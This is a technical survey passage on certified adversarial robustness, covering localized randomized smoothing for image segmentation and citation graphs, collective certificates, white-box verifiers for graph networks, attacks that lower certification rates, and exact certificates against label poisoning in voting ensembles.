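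Gosch and colleagues divide the labels or edges of the training graph among many networks and take a majority vote. Division alone leaves each network with too little data. On Cora-ML, 80 networks reached about 40% accuracy, compared with 79% for a single network trained on everything. Letting each network fill in missing labels or edges from its own predictions restored accuracy to around 80% in the tests against flipped labels and greatly increased the certified shares.

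Their guarantee still treats each node separately. Each flipped label and each added or deleted edge affects only one of the networks, so an attacker who makes $r$ such changes can corrupt only $r$ networks, and these are the same for every node. A program like that of Chen and colleagues could include this constraint and might certify more predictions without retraining.

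## Predictions that depend mostly on nearby input

The collective certificate from 2021 helps only if each prediction ignores most of the input. It could be used on APPNP only after the network's weaker long-range connections were cut. Image segmentation, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it shows, raises the same problem. A pixel's label can depend on the whole photograph, but it usually depends mostly on the surrounding pixels. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, call such models softly local. The important part of the input need not be nearby. A transformer, for instance, can attend to every word of a text but may rely mainly on a few words far apart.

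### Why masking by receptive field gains nothing

In a softly local model, each receptive field is the whole input, so the 2021 certificate has no changes to discard and equals the separate count. The underlying problem is that each base certificate is a ball, which restricts the length of a perturbation but not its location. Suppose ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies a pixel in the top left corner up to radius 0.3 and one in the bottom right corner up to 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.6 is outside both balls, wherever in the image it falls. If an attacker applied all of it to the top left corner, the bottom right pixel's label would probably not change, but the two certificates cannot prove this.

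### Different noise for each output

Schuchardt and colleagues obtain this missing information with localized randomized smoothing, which gives each output its own noise, weak on the input that matters most to it and strong elsewhere. For segmentation, they divide the image into a grid. To label one cell, they draw noisy copies of the whole image, with the weakest noise in that cell and stronger noise in more distant ones, which keeps most of the detail the network needs. The network segments every copy, but only the labels inside the chosen cell count towards the majority vote. They repeat this for each cell and join the pieces into one segmentation.

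The certificate for one output follows from the usual Gaussian radius. Let $\sigma_{n,d}$ be the standard deviation of the noise on input value $d$ when smoothing output $n$, and $p_n$ the vote share of the winning label. Dividing each input value by its own noise level turns the noise into a standard Gaussian, for which the certified radius is $\Phi^{-1}(p_n)$. In the original units, the prediction is therefore safe if

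$$\sum_d \frac{\delta_d^2}{\sigma_{n,d}^2}\;<\;\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_n)\big)^2 .$$

The certified region is an ellipsoid that reaches furthest along the inputs with the most noise. In the general form used by Schuchardt and colleagues, this reads

$$\sum_d w_{n,d}\,b_d<\eta_n ,$$

where $b_d=\delta_d^2$ is the part of the budget spent on input $d$, and the weight $w_{n,d}=1/\sigma_{n,d}^2$ determines how much that spending counts against output $n$. The threshold $\eta_n$ grows with the vote share. Eiras and coauthors had already derived the Gaussian version for single predictions.

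The half-space argument covers every base classifier, so the inequality holds for any network, local or not, and any noise levels. Locality only guides the choice of noise levels. If heavy noise hides input that the network depends on, accuracy and vote shares fall, but the certificates stay valid. In contrast, a wrongly specified receptive field would invalidate the 2021 certificate. By the earlier definition, each base certificate is black-box, and knowledge about the model enters through the design of the smoothed classifier. The noise also limits how strongly distant input can influence the smoothed prediction, even if the base classifier relies on it heavily.

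### Two outputs and two inputs

Suppose a model has two input values and two outputs. Output 1 is smoothed with noise levels $(0.5, 2)$ and output 2 with $(2, 0.5)$, and both have a vote share of 0.9. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)^2\approx1.64$, the two predictions are safe as long as

$$4b_1+0.25\,b_2<1.64\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25\,b_1+4b_2<1.64 .$$

The smallest perturbation that breaks the first certificate changes only the first input. It requires $b_1=0.41$, which is a length of 0.64. This raises the left side of the second inequality only to 0.10, so output 2 remains safe. To break both certificates, the attacker has to reverse both inequalities. Adding the reversed inequalities gives $4.25\,(b_1+b_2)\ge3.28$, so the total must be at least 0.77, a perturbation of length 0.88. An even split with $b_1=b_2=0.39$ achieves this minimum.

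For perturbations of length between 0.64 and 0.88, at least one of the two predictions therefore stays the same under every attack, although counting them separately certifies neither. If both outputs used noise of 0.5 on both inputs and kept their vote share of 0.9, each would have a circular certificate of radius 0.64, and one perturbation of that length would break both.

Making the distant noise stronger could not have increased the gain much. If it were infinite, breaking both certificates would take a perturbation of length 0.91, $\sqrt2$ times 0.64. In general, when $k$ outputs depend on separate inputs and each has radius $R$, an attacker can break them all with a perturbation of length $\sqrt k\,R$, because the squared lengths of the separate changes add up. In a graph, the numbers of changes to separate receptive fields add up directly, so breaking $k$ predictions takes $k$ times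 as many changes as breaking one. This difference is one reason to expect smaller gains in segmentation than the factor of 49 on Citeseer.

### Finding the attacker's best split

For $N$ outputs and a perturbation of length at most $r$, the attacker's best split of the budget solves

$$\min_{b\ge0,\;t}\ N-\sum_n t_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_d w_{n,d}\,b_d\ \ge\ \eta_n t_n\ \text{ for every } n,\qquad \sum_d b_d\le r^2 ,$$

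where $t_n$ is again 1 for a broken certificate and 0 otherwise. This is the budget problem of the 2021 certificate with graded weights in place of a yes-or-no receptive field. The 2021 program may need several constraints for each prediction, but here one weighted sum is enough.

Allowing fractional values of $t_n$ again makes the program faster to solve. For an attack of length 0.8 in the example, the relaxed program returns 0.34 surviving predictions, which rounds up to one.

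The program would still be large for photographs. The test images have 166 by 250 pixels, which means 124,500 colour values and 41,500 labels. But all input values within a grid cell have the same noise and so the same weight. Only the total budget allocated to the cell matters, so one variable per cell can replace thousands with no loss. Outputs in the same cell differ only in their thresholds $\eta_n$. Rounding these down to a fixed set of values lets many outputs share one variable, but makes the certificates slightly smaller. With 24 cells and 2,048 threshold values per cell, the program has at most 49,176 variables at any resolution.

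### Sharing noise to save samples

Every pixel could have its own noise pattern, but each pattern needs its own noisy copies of the image. At 10,240 copies per pattern, 41,500 pixels would require about 425 million runs of the network per image. Using one pattern for each cell of a $3\times5$ grid reduces this to 153,600 runs, because all the pixels in a cell share the same copies.

Because pixels in the same grid cell share a noise distribution, the noise fits each pixel less closely. A pixel at the edge of its cell has close neighbours in the next cell, where the noise is stronger. A finer grid would reduce this problem but require more samples.

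Even with 15 patterns, if the total number of runs is fixed, each output gets only a fifteenth of the samples that ordinary smoothing would give it. The certifier must also divide the permitted chance of error among all the pixels. With 41,500 pixels and a total allowance of 1%, a unanimous vote of 10,240 copies certifies a radius of about $2.97\sigma$, while a unanimous vote of 153,600 copies certifies $3.72\sigma$. Ordinary smoothing can thus certify a 25% larger radius at the same noise level, before counting any gain from the collective program.

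### The baseline for segmentation

Certified segmentation has a shorter history than certified classification, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) still describes robust segmentation as comparatively little studied. It credits Fischer and coauthors with first applying randomized smoothing to segmentation. They found that certifying every pixel at once in the ordinary way takes too many samples, because a few uncertain pixels raise the number needed for the whole image.

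SegCertify adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. It sets one threshold $\tau$ for the vote share and abstains on every pixel below it (*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, 2025). The remaining pixels all get the same radius, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. With $\sigma=0.2$ and $\tau=0.75$, this radius is 0.13, even for a pixel whose vote share of 0.99 would support a radius of 0.47.

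Schuchardt and colleagues strengthen this baseline by giving each pixel its own confidence bound and counting the certified pixels. Localized smoothing can reproduce the baseline by using a grid with a single cell, so the comparison tests whether more cells help.

### Results on photographs

The main tests use 100 images from Pascal-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and U-Net, a common segmentation network. They measure accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIOU), which is the number of pixels that have a class in both the prediction and the true labelling, divided by the number that have it in either, averaged over classes. They measure robustness by the average certifiable radius, the area under the curve of certified accuracy against attack length. In the example with two outputs, this radius rises from 0.64 to 0.76 if both predictions are correct. It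 is not comparable with the average over budgets that gave 351 on Citeseer.

To test the method under ideal conditions, Schuchardt and colleagues made a strictly local network by cutting each image into four parts and running U-Net on each part alone. On this network, localized smoothing had the same accuracy as the strengthened SegCertify and larger average radii. Schuchardt and colleagues report an improvement of up to 22.4 percentage points, which is ambiguous because a radius is a length. Both methods did better than center smoothing, an earlier technique by Kumar and Goldstein that can bound how many labels change together.

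For the unmodified U-Net, they used a $3\times5$ grid, with noise that grows with distance from the cell being labelled. In one setting, the noise has a minimum level of 0.15 and a nominal maximum of 1. Their formula gives 0.32 in adjacent cells and 0.83 four columns away, so a change four columns away counts about 31 times less than one in the cell itself. Counted separately, these certificates cover changes of length at most 0.45, roughly the limit for a unanimous vote of 10,240 copies at $\sigma=0.15$. The collective program raises this limit to 1.15 and outperforms ordinary smoothing with $\sigma=0.2$, whereas the separate count did not.

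Schuchardt and colleagues then varied the noise levels and looked for settings that beat ordinary smoothing on both accuracy and average radius. The table also includes their tests of a different network, DeepLabv3, on 50 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset.

| Network and data | Samples per pixel: localized | Ordinary smoothing | Models for which localized smoothing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
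| U-Net, Pascal-VOC | 10,240 | 10,240 | mIOU above 35.3% |
| U-Net, Pascal-VOC | 10,240 | 153,600 | mIOU of 52.4–57.8% or above 60.8% |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 153,600 | 153,600 | mIOU below 21% |
| DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | 6,400 | 153,600 | mIOU below 11% |

The first row supports the idea that U-Net is local enough to benefit from localized smoothing. In one comparison, ordinary smoothing with $\sigma=0.1$ reached an mIOU of 46.3% and an average radius of 0.24, while localized smoothing with levels from 0.09 to a nominal maximum of 0.2 reached 52.4% and 0.25. Part of this difference may come from training. Each noise setting had its own network, and the networks for localized smoothing were trained on 15 noisy versions of each image at every step, one for each cell, instead of one.

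The second row, which is the relevant one for someone with a fixed computing budget, gives both methods the same total number of network runs, and most of the advantage disappears. According to the paper's summary, localized smoothing beats existing certificates on segmentation. That result depends on giving it 15 times as many runs, a limitation that is missing from the summary but stated clearly in the experimental section.

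The linear program takes little time to solve. For U-Net, solving it took 1.8 seconds for each attack length, while drawing 153,600 samples took 70 seconds per image.

### When the network is not local enough

On Cityscapes, localized smoothing performed worse than ordinary smoothing for every reasonably accurate model, even with 24 times as many network runs. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest three possible causes. To save computation, they trained these networks with the same noise everywhere rather than the localized noise used for certification. The noise pattern was based only on distance between cells, so it may not match the parts of the image the network uses. And DeepLabv3 may be less local than U-Net, because its filters skip pixels to cover a wider area. The experiment changed all three at once, so we can't separate their effects.

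If the network needs distant input, heavy noise there lowers its accuracy or splits the vote. The certifier can reduce the distant noise, but this makes the weights more equal and the collective gain smaller. With equal noise everywhere, the gain is zero and the method reduces to ordinary smoothing.

### Weighted certificates for binary data

Graphs need a different base certificate because their features are binary. The exact method of Bojchevski and colleagues, described in the first section, becomes exponentially slower as the number of different flip probabilities grows, and localized smoothing uses many. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore average the network's scores instead of its labels, and use both the mean $m$ and the variance $v$ of the winning class's score.

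Let $\rho$ be the average likelihood ratio between the attacked and the clean noise, taken over noisy copies of the attacked input. It is 1 if there is no attack and grows as the two distributions move apart. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean score after the attack is at least $m-\sqrt{v(\rho-1)}$, so the prediction is safe if

$$\rho<1+\frac{(m-\tfrac12)^2}{v}.$$

(The theorem in the paper's main text omits the square, but its proof includes it.) A low variance helps because scores that barely change with the noise cannot differ much between two overlapping noise distributions.

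The noise flips each bit independently, so $\rho$ is a product with one factor for each changed bit. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum, and the certificate acquires the weighted form that the linear program needs. The threshold is $\eta=\ln\!\big(1+(m-\tfrac12)^2/v\big)$. With addition probability $p_+$ and deletion probability $p_-$, the weights are

$$w^{\text{del}}=\ln\!\left(\frac{(1-p_+)^2}{p_-}+\frac{p_+^2}{1-p_-}\right),\qquad w^{\text{add}}=\ln\!\left(\frac{p_-^2}{1-p_+}+\frac{(1-p_-)^2}{p_+}\right).$$

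For $p_+=0.01$ and $p_-=0.6$, a deletion has weight 0.49 and an addition 2.80. Suppose the mean score is 0.8. If the variance is 0.16, the maximum for this mean, the threshold is 0.45 and the new certificate does not cover one deletion. The exact method covers one deletion at a vote share of 0.8, as the first section showed. If the variance is 0.04, the threshold rises to 1.18 and the new certificate covers two deletions. The new certificate can therefore be weaker or stronger than the exact one, depending on the variance of the scores.

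### Reproducing the strict-locality certificate

Schuchardt and colleagues prove that localized smoothing can give the same guarantees as the 2021 certificate when both use the sparsity-aware noise of Bojchevski and colleagues, which adds and deletes bits with separate probabilities.

The proof chooses a particular noise for each prediction. Inside the receptive field, the flip probabilities are the same as in the 2021 certificate. Outside it, every bit flips with probability one half, which erases it completely. A strictly local network ignores those bits anyway, so its scores keep the same mean and variance, and the threshold $\eta_n$ does not change. The weights inside the receptive field do not change either. Outside, both weights become

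$$\ln\!\left(\frac{0.5^2}{0.5}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.5}\right)=\ln 1=0 .$$

Changes outside the receptive field therefore do not count against the prediction, just as if the certifier had masked them, and the two optimisation problems are identical. For Gaussian noise, the corresponding step is to let $\sigma$ grow without limit outside the receptive field, so the weight $1/\sigma^2$ tends to zero.

The proof assumes that the model is strictly local with known receptive fields, and that both methods use the variance-based certificate for single predictions. The 2021 experiments on graphs instead used the exact certificates of Bojchevski and colleagues for their smoothed models, and these can cover attacks that the variance-based certificates miss, as the example with a variance of 0.16 shows. Under the proof's assumptions, erasing distant bits can replace masking, but localized smoothing might not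 match every published result for the older method.

### Results on citation graphs

On Citeseer, Schuchardt and colleagues certified APPNP without cutting its long-range connections. They divided the graph into five clusters and ranked the clusters by how many edges connect them, since linked papers tend to share a field. To label a paper, they deleted words at random, with the lowest probability in the most closely connected cluster and probabilities up to 0.95 in the others. They added words with probability 0.01 in every cluster. If the lowest deletion probability is 0.75, a deleted word has weight 0.27 at that level and 0.03 at the highest, so deletions in the least related cluster count about one-eighth as much.

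Both methods drew 500,000 samples in total, so localized smoothing had only 100,000 for each prediction. Against attackers who delete words, its average certifiable radius was still up to three times that of ordinary smoothing with the exact certificate, whose best value was 5.67 deletions. Its most accurate models were also about 7 percentage points more accurate than the best ordinary ones. Schuchardt and colleagues suspect that deleting many words from distant papers regularizes the model while preserving the words that matter.

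Part of the improvement in radius comes from the variance-based certificate, which outperformed the exact one even when the noise was the same everywhere and each prediction was certified separately. Localized smoothing still did better when both methods used the variance-based certificate, with significantly larger radii and the same 7-point difference in accuracy. In one setting, the localized certificates beat the baseline for up to 15 deletions without the linear program. Adding the linear program significantly raised certified accuracy for attacks of five or more deletions.

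The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On Cora-ML, localized smoothing gave average radii at least 50% larger than any from ordinary smoothing with an 8.6% loss in accuracy, or 20% larger with accuracy 2.8 percentage points lower. It also increased average radii against deletions by at least 50% in some settings for a six-layer graph convolutional network, whose receptive fields cover most or all of Citeseer.

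Against added words, localized smoothing had a much smaller advantage with APPNP on Citeseer, and it could not beat the most robust ordinary models on Cora-ML or with the six-layer network. For that network, Schuchardt and colleagues traced the problem largely to the base certificates, whose average radii were at least 50% smaller than the best exact ones. The base certificates are weak against added words because each added word has a large weight unless the noise deletes nearly all the words. With $p_+=0.01$, for example, the weight is 1.92 at a deletion probability of 0.75. Raising $p_+$ to 0.1 or 0.2 would also reduce the weight, but would fill the sparse feature lists with random words.

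## When the added knowledge holds and what it costs

A wrong guess about locality makes localized smoothing less accurate but leaves its certificates valid. Most of the other methods give valid certificates only if their added knowledge is true. The table compares these methods with ordinary smoothing, which uses only votes, and with white-box verification, which uses the network's weights.

| Added knowledge | True by design? | What the method certifies | Extra cost |
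|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary smoothing) | Nothing to check | One prediction | None |
| Gradient of the vote share | No, the certifier estimates it with a set chance of error | One prediction, over a larger region | More noisy copies |
| Lipschitz constant of the base model | Only in specially built networks; otherwise the certifier must bound it | One prediction, at a larger radius | A restricted architecture, or a bound too loose to help |
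| Message passing along known edges | Yes, if the attacker cannot change the edges | One node's label when the attacker rewrites whole nodes | A search for paths |
| Receptive fields | Yes, if they allow for every graph the attacker could create | How many labels survive one attack | A linear program |
| Rough locality | The proof does not need it | How many labels survive one attack | Separate noisy copies for each group of outputs, and a linear program |
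| All weights (white-box verification) | Yes | The base model itself, with certainty | A new proof for each architecture, and memory that grows with the network |

### If the attacker can change the edges

Message interception counts paths in a fixed graph. In the earlier example, the noise deletes edges with probability 0.31 and ablates nodes with probability 0.794, and a vote share of 0.8 is enough to certify the prediction against three attacked nodes two edges away. Suppose the attacker also connects one of these nodes directly to the target. The new edge survives in 69% of the noisy copies, and even when the attacked node is ablated, it still sends the target a message that is absent from the clean graph. The target therefore receives different information in more than half of the copies, and the proof fails.

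Scholten and colleagues say that their certificates can account for changed edges only if the certifier knows the altered graph. When smoothing deletes edges, the certificates can also cover attackers who insert or delete nodes, because a node with no remaining edges cannot influence any other. But the certifier must also know how those nodes connect to the target. It can identify the nodes an attacker could delete from a clean graph, or those an attacker could have inserted from an attacked one.

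Schuchardt and colleagues' collective certificates remain valid but weaken when the attacker can add edges, because they then treat the whole graph as every node's receptive field. This removes most of their advantage over certifying each node separately. Using the clean graph's receptive fields instead would invalidate the proof.

Sparsification strengthens interception certificates by removing paths, but an attacker might influence which edges it removes. Scholten and colleagues assume that the attack happens after sparsification. Their sparsifier chooses edges from the graph's structure alone, so an attacker who changes only features could not affect it anyway. The assumption matters if the attacker can change edges, or if the sparsifier drops edges between nodes with dissimilar features. In the second case, an attacker might change a feature so that the sparsifier removes an edge carrying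 a clean neighbour's message, and the proof then fails because the path count doesn't account for that removal.

Running the rule on each noisy copy, after the ablation, would restore a weaker proof. If the noise ablates every attacked node, the rule makes the same choices on the clean and the attacked graph. But the guarantee would come from ablation alone. Deleting edges would no longer help, because the attacker's features can influence the rule without crossing an edge.

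### Operations that bypass the edges

Some graph networks normalise each node's features using an average over all nodes. In the row of papers A–B–C–D, with features 0, 0, 0 and 9, subtracting the average of 2.25 turns A's feature into −2.25. If an attacker changes D's feature to 1, the average falls to 0.25 and A's feature becomes −0.25, so D influences A in a single step even though they are three edges apart.

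A collective certificate that still used two-hop receptive fields would be invalid. One that used the whole graph as every node's receptive field would be valid, but no better than counting the nodes certified separately. For message interception, the path bound fails, but ablation still hides the attacker's features before the network computes the average, so the proof still holds with the weaker bound $\Delta=1-p_a^{\rho}$.

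Global pooling, which merges the representations of all nodes into one, has the same effect if the network feeds the result back into the node predictions. Batch normalisation is usually harmless, because at test time it normally uses averages stored during training. The certifier has to check the code for such details.

### Approximate Lipschitz bounds

A bound on the Lipschitz constant that is too high only shrinks the certificate, but one that is too low invalidates the proof. Smoothing limits the resulting error. With noise of 0.12 and an average score of 0.8, a constant of 4 gives a radius of 0.119. If the true constant is 8, the valid radius is only about 0.106, so attacks between these two lengths might succeed. The standard smoothing radius of 0.101 remains valid whatever the true constant is. A certificate based on the Lipschitz constant alone has no such guaranteed minimum, because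 halving the constant doubles the radius.

A black-box certificate also remains valid if the certifier wrongly assumes that rotating the input never changes the prediction. A network trained on rotated images may have this property only approximately, which invalidates the extension of the certificate to rotated inputs but not the original certified ball. If the assumption behind a collective certificate is false, the count of predictions certified separately still holds. Message interception retains less of its guarantee when its assumption is false, since ablation alone still covers rewritten features but not added edges. Reporting the black-box result alongside the gray-box one would let users see how much of a guarantee depends on the added knowledge.

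### What a fair comparison needs

Gradients, Lipschitz constants and receptive fields can all strengthen a smoothed classifier's certificate without changing the classifier. To measure the gain, one can compute the certificate with and without this knowledge, using the same noisy copies of the input, confidence level and attacker. Any difference then comes from the added knowledge and from having to estimate it.

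Message interception and localized smoothing use different noise, and therefore a different smoothed classifier. Comparisons involving them have to report accuracy together with robustness, because heavier noise can improve one while worsening the other. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input with a vote share of 0.75, which certifies every input but is useless. Comparisons also have to give both methods the same total number of network runs and an equally thorough search for good noise settings. When a fixed number of runs was split among localized smoothing's noise patterns, the method lost most of its advantage on photographs.

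The threat model is the hardest condition to equalise, as the comparison between message interception and the black-box certificate for changed words showed.

Comparing smoothing with white-box methods is even harder, because they need different computing resources. Cullen and colleagues point out that smoothing runs the model many times, but the runs can happen in parallel and need only enough memory to hold the model. Methods that propagate bounds through the network usually need a single pass, but their time and memory requirements limit the size of the model. Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they support fewer architectures and often give smaller certificates. An annual competition compares white-box verifiers using shared code and prescribed hardware, but it includes neither smoothing nor Lipschitz methods.

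*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* collects ImageNet figures that roughly show the trade-off between certified accuracy and computation. At a Euclidean radius of 0.14, smoothing correctly classified and certified 56.1% of images, using 2,000 network runs per image. The best Lipschitz network in the comparison reached 41.2% with one run per image. The architectures differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to the proofs alone.

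### White-box certificates for graph networks

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first certificate for graph convolutional networks against changes to node features. The attacker may change at most $Q$ binary features in total and at most $q$ at any one node. The method searches for the predicted class's smallest margin over each other class under these attacks. If all these margins are positive, no permitted attack changes the label. Like the gray-box methods, it uses the receptive field, discarding every node too far away to affect the prediction.

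Finding the exact minimum is too hard, because the features are binary and the network is not convex. Zügner and Günnemann therefore let the features take fractional values and relax each ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the attack can move a ReLU's input anywhere between $-1$ and 3, the relaxation allows every output between the true value and the straight line that rises from 0 at input $-1$ to 3 at input 3. At an input of 0, the output may then be anything from 0 to 0.75. This gives a linear program whose minimum cannot exceed the true one, so a positive minimum still proves robustness.

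The relaxed program has an optimal solution in which all features are 0 or 1, so the solution is a concrete attack. If the attack changes the real network's label, the node is certainly not robust. Some nodes may remain undecided. A smoothing certificate cannot prove that a node is not robust, because its worst-case classifier may not resemble the real one. Zügner and Günnemann also trained networks using the bound, which in some cases increased robustness by a factor of four with little loss of accuracy.

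The proof depends on the architecture. When the edges are fixed, a graph convolutional layer is linear apart from the ReLU. In an attention network, the weight of each neighbour depends on the features, so the same linear program cannot describe the layer. Changing the edges also removes this linearity, because it changes how the network scales each message. The Technical University of Munich's *Robust GCN* page lists a separate 2020 certificate by the same researchers for edge changes. Message interception covers convolutional and attention networks with a single proof, but it certifies only the smoothed classifier.

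*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) gives a broader white-box proof, for a class of models that includes graph neural networks and label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges. The proof uses connections to PageRank, a measure of a node's importance, and to Markov decision processes, which model sequences of choices. The certificate against changed edges is exact for many kinds of attacker. Scholten and colleagues still count it among the certificates for specific architectures, since many message-passing networks fall outside the class.

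### What a certificate tells its user

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a deployed model secure, mainly because users don't know whether someone has already attacked the input they receive. Suppose a clean image has a certified radius of 0.4, and an attacker moves it a distance of 1, to a point where the smoothed classifier gives a wrong label with a certified radius of 0.3. The certificate at the new point is correct, but it guarantees only that the wrong label will not change within that radius.

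Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable information a user can act on is the absence of a certificate. This goes too far if the user knows the attacker's budget. If no attack can be longer than 0.3 and the certified radius is at least that large, the clean image must lie within the certified ball and get the same label as the received one. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but they object that the label may still be wrong and that real attackers do not necessarily keep to the bound. If the label is wrong when the bound holds, the attack did not cause the error.

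They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where not to search, and recommend disclosing them only to trusted users. In reply to the argument that partial protection is better than none, they say the word "guarantee" can make users complacent. Gray-box certificates are even harder to explain to users, who also have to know, for example, that the guarantee assumes fixed edges.

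### Attacks on the certificates themselves

An attacker can make a certificate unavailable without proving it false. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) searches for harmful edge changes with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidate attacks, combines them and alters them at random. Because the search needs no gradients, it can directly minimise the share of certified nodes.

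They tested this on Cora-ML with the sparse smoothing of Bojchevski and colleagues. In one setting, the noise deleted edges with probability 0.4 and added them with probability 0.001, and the certificate had to cover an attacker deleting three edges. The winning class then needs about 97% of the votes for a node to be certified, by the knapsack argument. The attacker only has to push the winning class below this threshold, which can happen without changing any label.

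When the attacker could change up to 5% of the edges attached to the attacked nodes, the share of nodes both correctly classified and certified fell below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. The smoothed classifier's accuracy stayed the same, so testing it on labelled nodes would not have revealed the attack. The attacker could change far more than three edges, so the result does not contradict any certificate. But a system that accepts only certified labels would have rejected many correct ones.

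Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not test gray-box certificates. An attacker would have to shift more votes against a method that certifies at lower vote shares, but if that method is message interception, added edges could also invalidate the proof.

Their search also lowered the accuracy of attacked networks by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. Part of the gap between certified and measured robustness on graphs therefore came from weak attacks rather than overly conservative proofs.

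### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reduces the computation needed for smoothing by using knowledge about the data instead of the model. An input passes its proxy certificate if the model's score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the certifier runs an ordinary certificate on a few hundred unlabelled clean inputs. The threshold must be high enough that inputs that fail the ordinary certificate rarely pass the proxy, because only those inputs can pass it falsely.

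The resulting guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future inputs. With a tolerance of 5%, at most 5% of inputs on average can have their label changed and still be approved. The rate may be higher for a particular class, or if the clean inputs come from a different distribution than the calibration set. A pointwise certificate, by contrast, bounds the chance of error for each input separately.

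The calibration has to allow for attacks, so it uses a stricter tolerance:

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, the tolerance is 2.7% at radius 0.14 and 0.4% at radius 0.5. With 500 calibration inputs, the proxy may approve at most 12 uncertified inputs at the smaller radius and one at the larger. At radius 0.75, the tolerance is below 0.1%, which is too small to establish with 500 inputs.

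For a standard ImageNet network, smoothing certified 70.1% of images at radius 0.14 and 54.7% at radius 0.5, while the proxy approved 56.1% and 29.0%. At the smaller radius, the proxy cut the certification step from 1,950 runs to one, but choosing the label still took 50, so the total fell from 2,000 to 51. Using the full certificate only when the proxy rejected an image raised the approved share to 72.4%, at an average of 829 runs. This exceeds smoothing's 70.1% because the weaker guarantee permits some false approvals.

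*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) describes a related method that returns a set of labels containing the true one with a chosen probability, even under attack. The method accepts a label if the model gives it a high score on enough noisy copies of the input, and lowers the required share to allow for an attack. It needs about 150 copies per CIFAR-10 image, whereas earlier methods needed around 10,000.

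The black-box bound depends only on the vote share, so one calculation is enough for all inputs. Gradients and path counts differ between inputs, so a gray-box bound would generally need a separate calculation for each. The proxy method accepts any valid certificate during calibration, so it could still use a gray-box certificate at that stage. A stronger certificate would leave fewer inputs that count as possible false approvals.

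### Exact certificates inside a vote

Voting among networks trained on separate parts of the labels, described earlier, protects against poisoned labels. The usual certificate assumes that one changed label is enough to flip a network's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the number of changed labels each network can withstand.

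Suppose four networks vote for A and one for B, so an attacker has to flip two votes. The black-box certificate assumes that one changed label can flip a vote, so it covers only one change. If flipping the four A votes takes at least 5, 12, 40 and 50 changes respectively, a successful attack needs at least 17, and a certificate that uses these minimums covers 16. With more than two classes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues solve a knapsack problem for each rival class, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of networks.

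The numbers for each network come from a white-box certificate for infinitely wide networks, which behave like simpler kernel methods. Under strong regularisation, a support vector machine gives every training example equal weight. With two classes, the prediction is then a sum of the training labels weighted by their similarity to the test input. The worst attack flips the labels that contribute most to the prediction until the prediction changes. This makes exact certification feasible on all of CIFAR-10, which is far more than the earlier method of Sabanayagam and colleagues could handle.

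On CIFAR-10, the new certificate covered a median of 219 changed labels with 10 networks and 173 with 1,000. With many networks, each one has so few labels that a single change can flip its vote, and the white-box advantage disappears. When regularisation was weak, adding networks helped at first. In several tests, a single network trained on all the labels had higher certified accuracy than the ensemble, so dividing the data can reduce provable robustness.

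The proof assumes that the attacker changes only labels, and most of the reported results also assume infinite width. A finite network only approximates the kernel method, so the certificate may not hold for it when the winning class has a small lead. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined voting with an existing certificate for finite networks and again found gains with small and moderate numbers of networks, but the existing certificates for finite networks are much looser.
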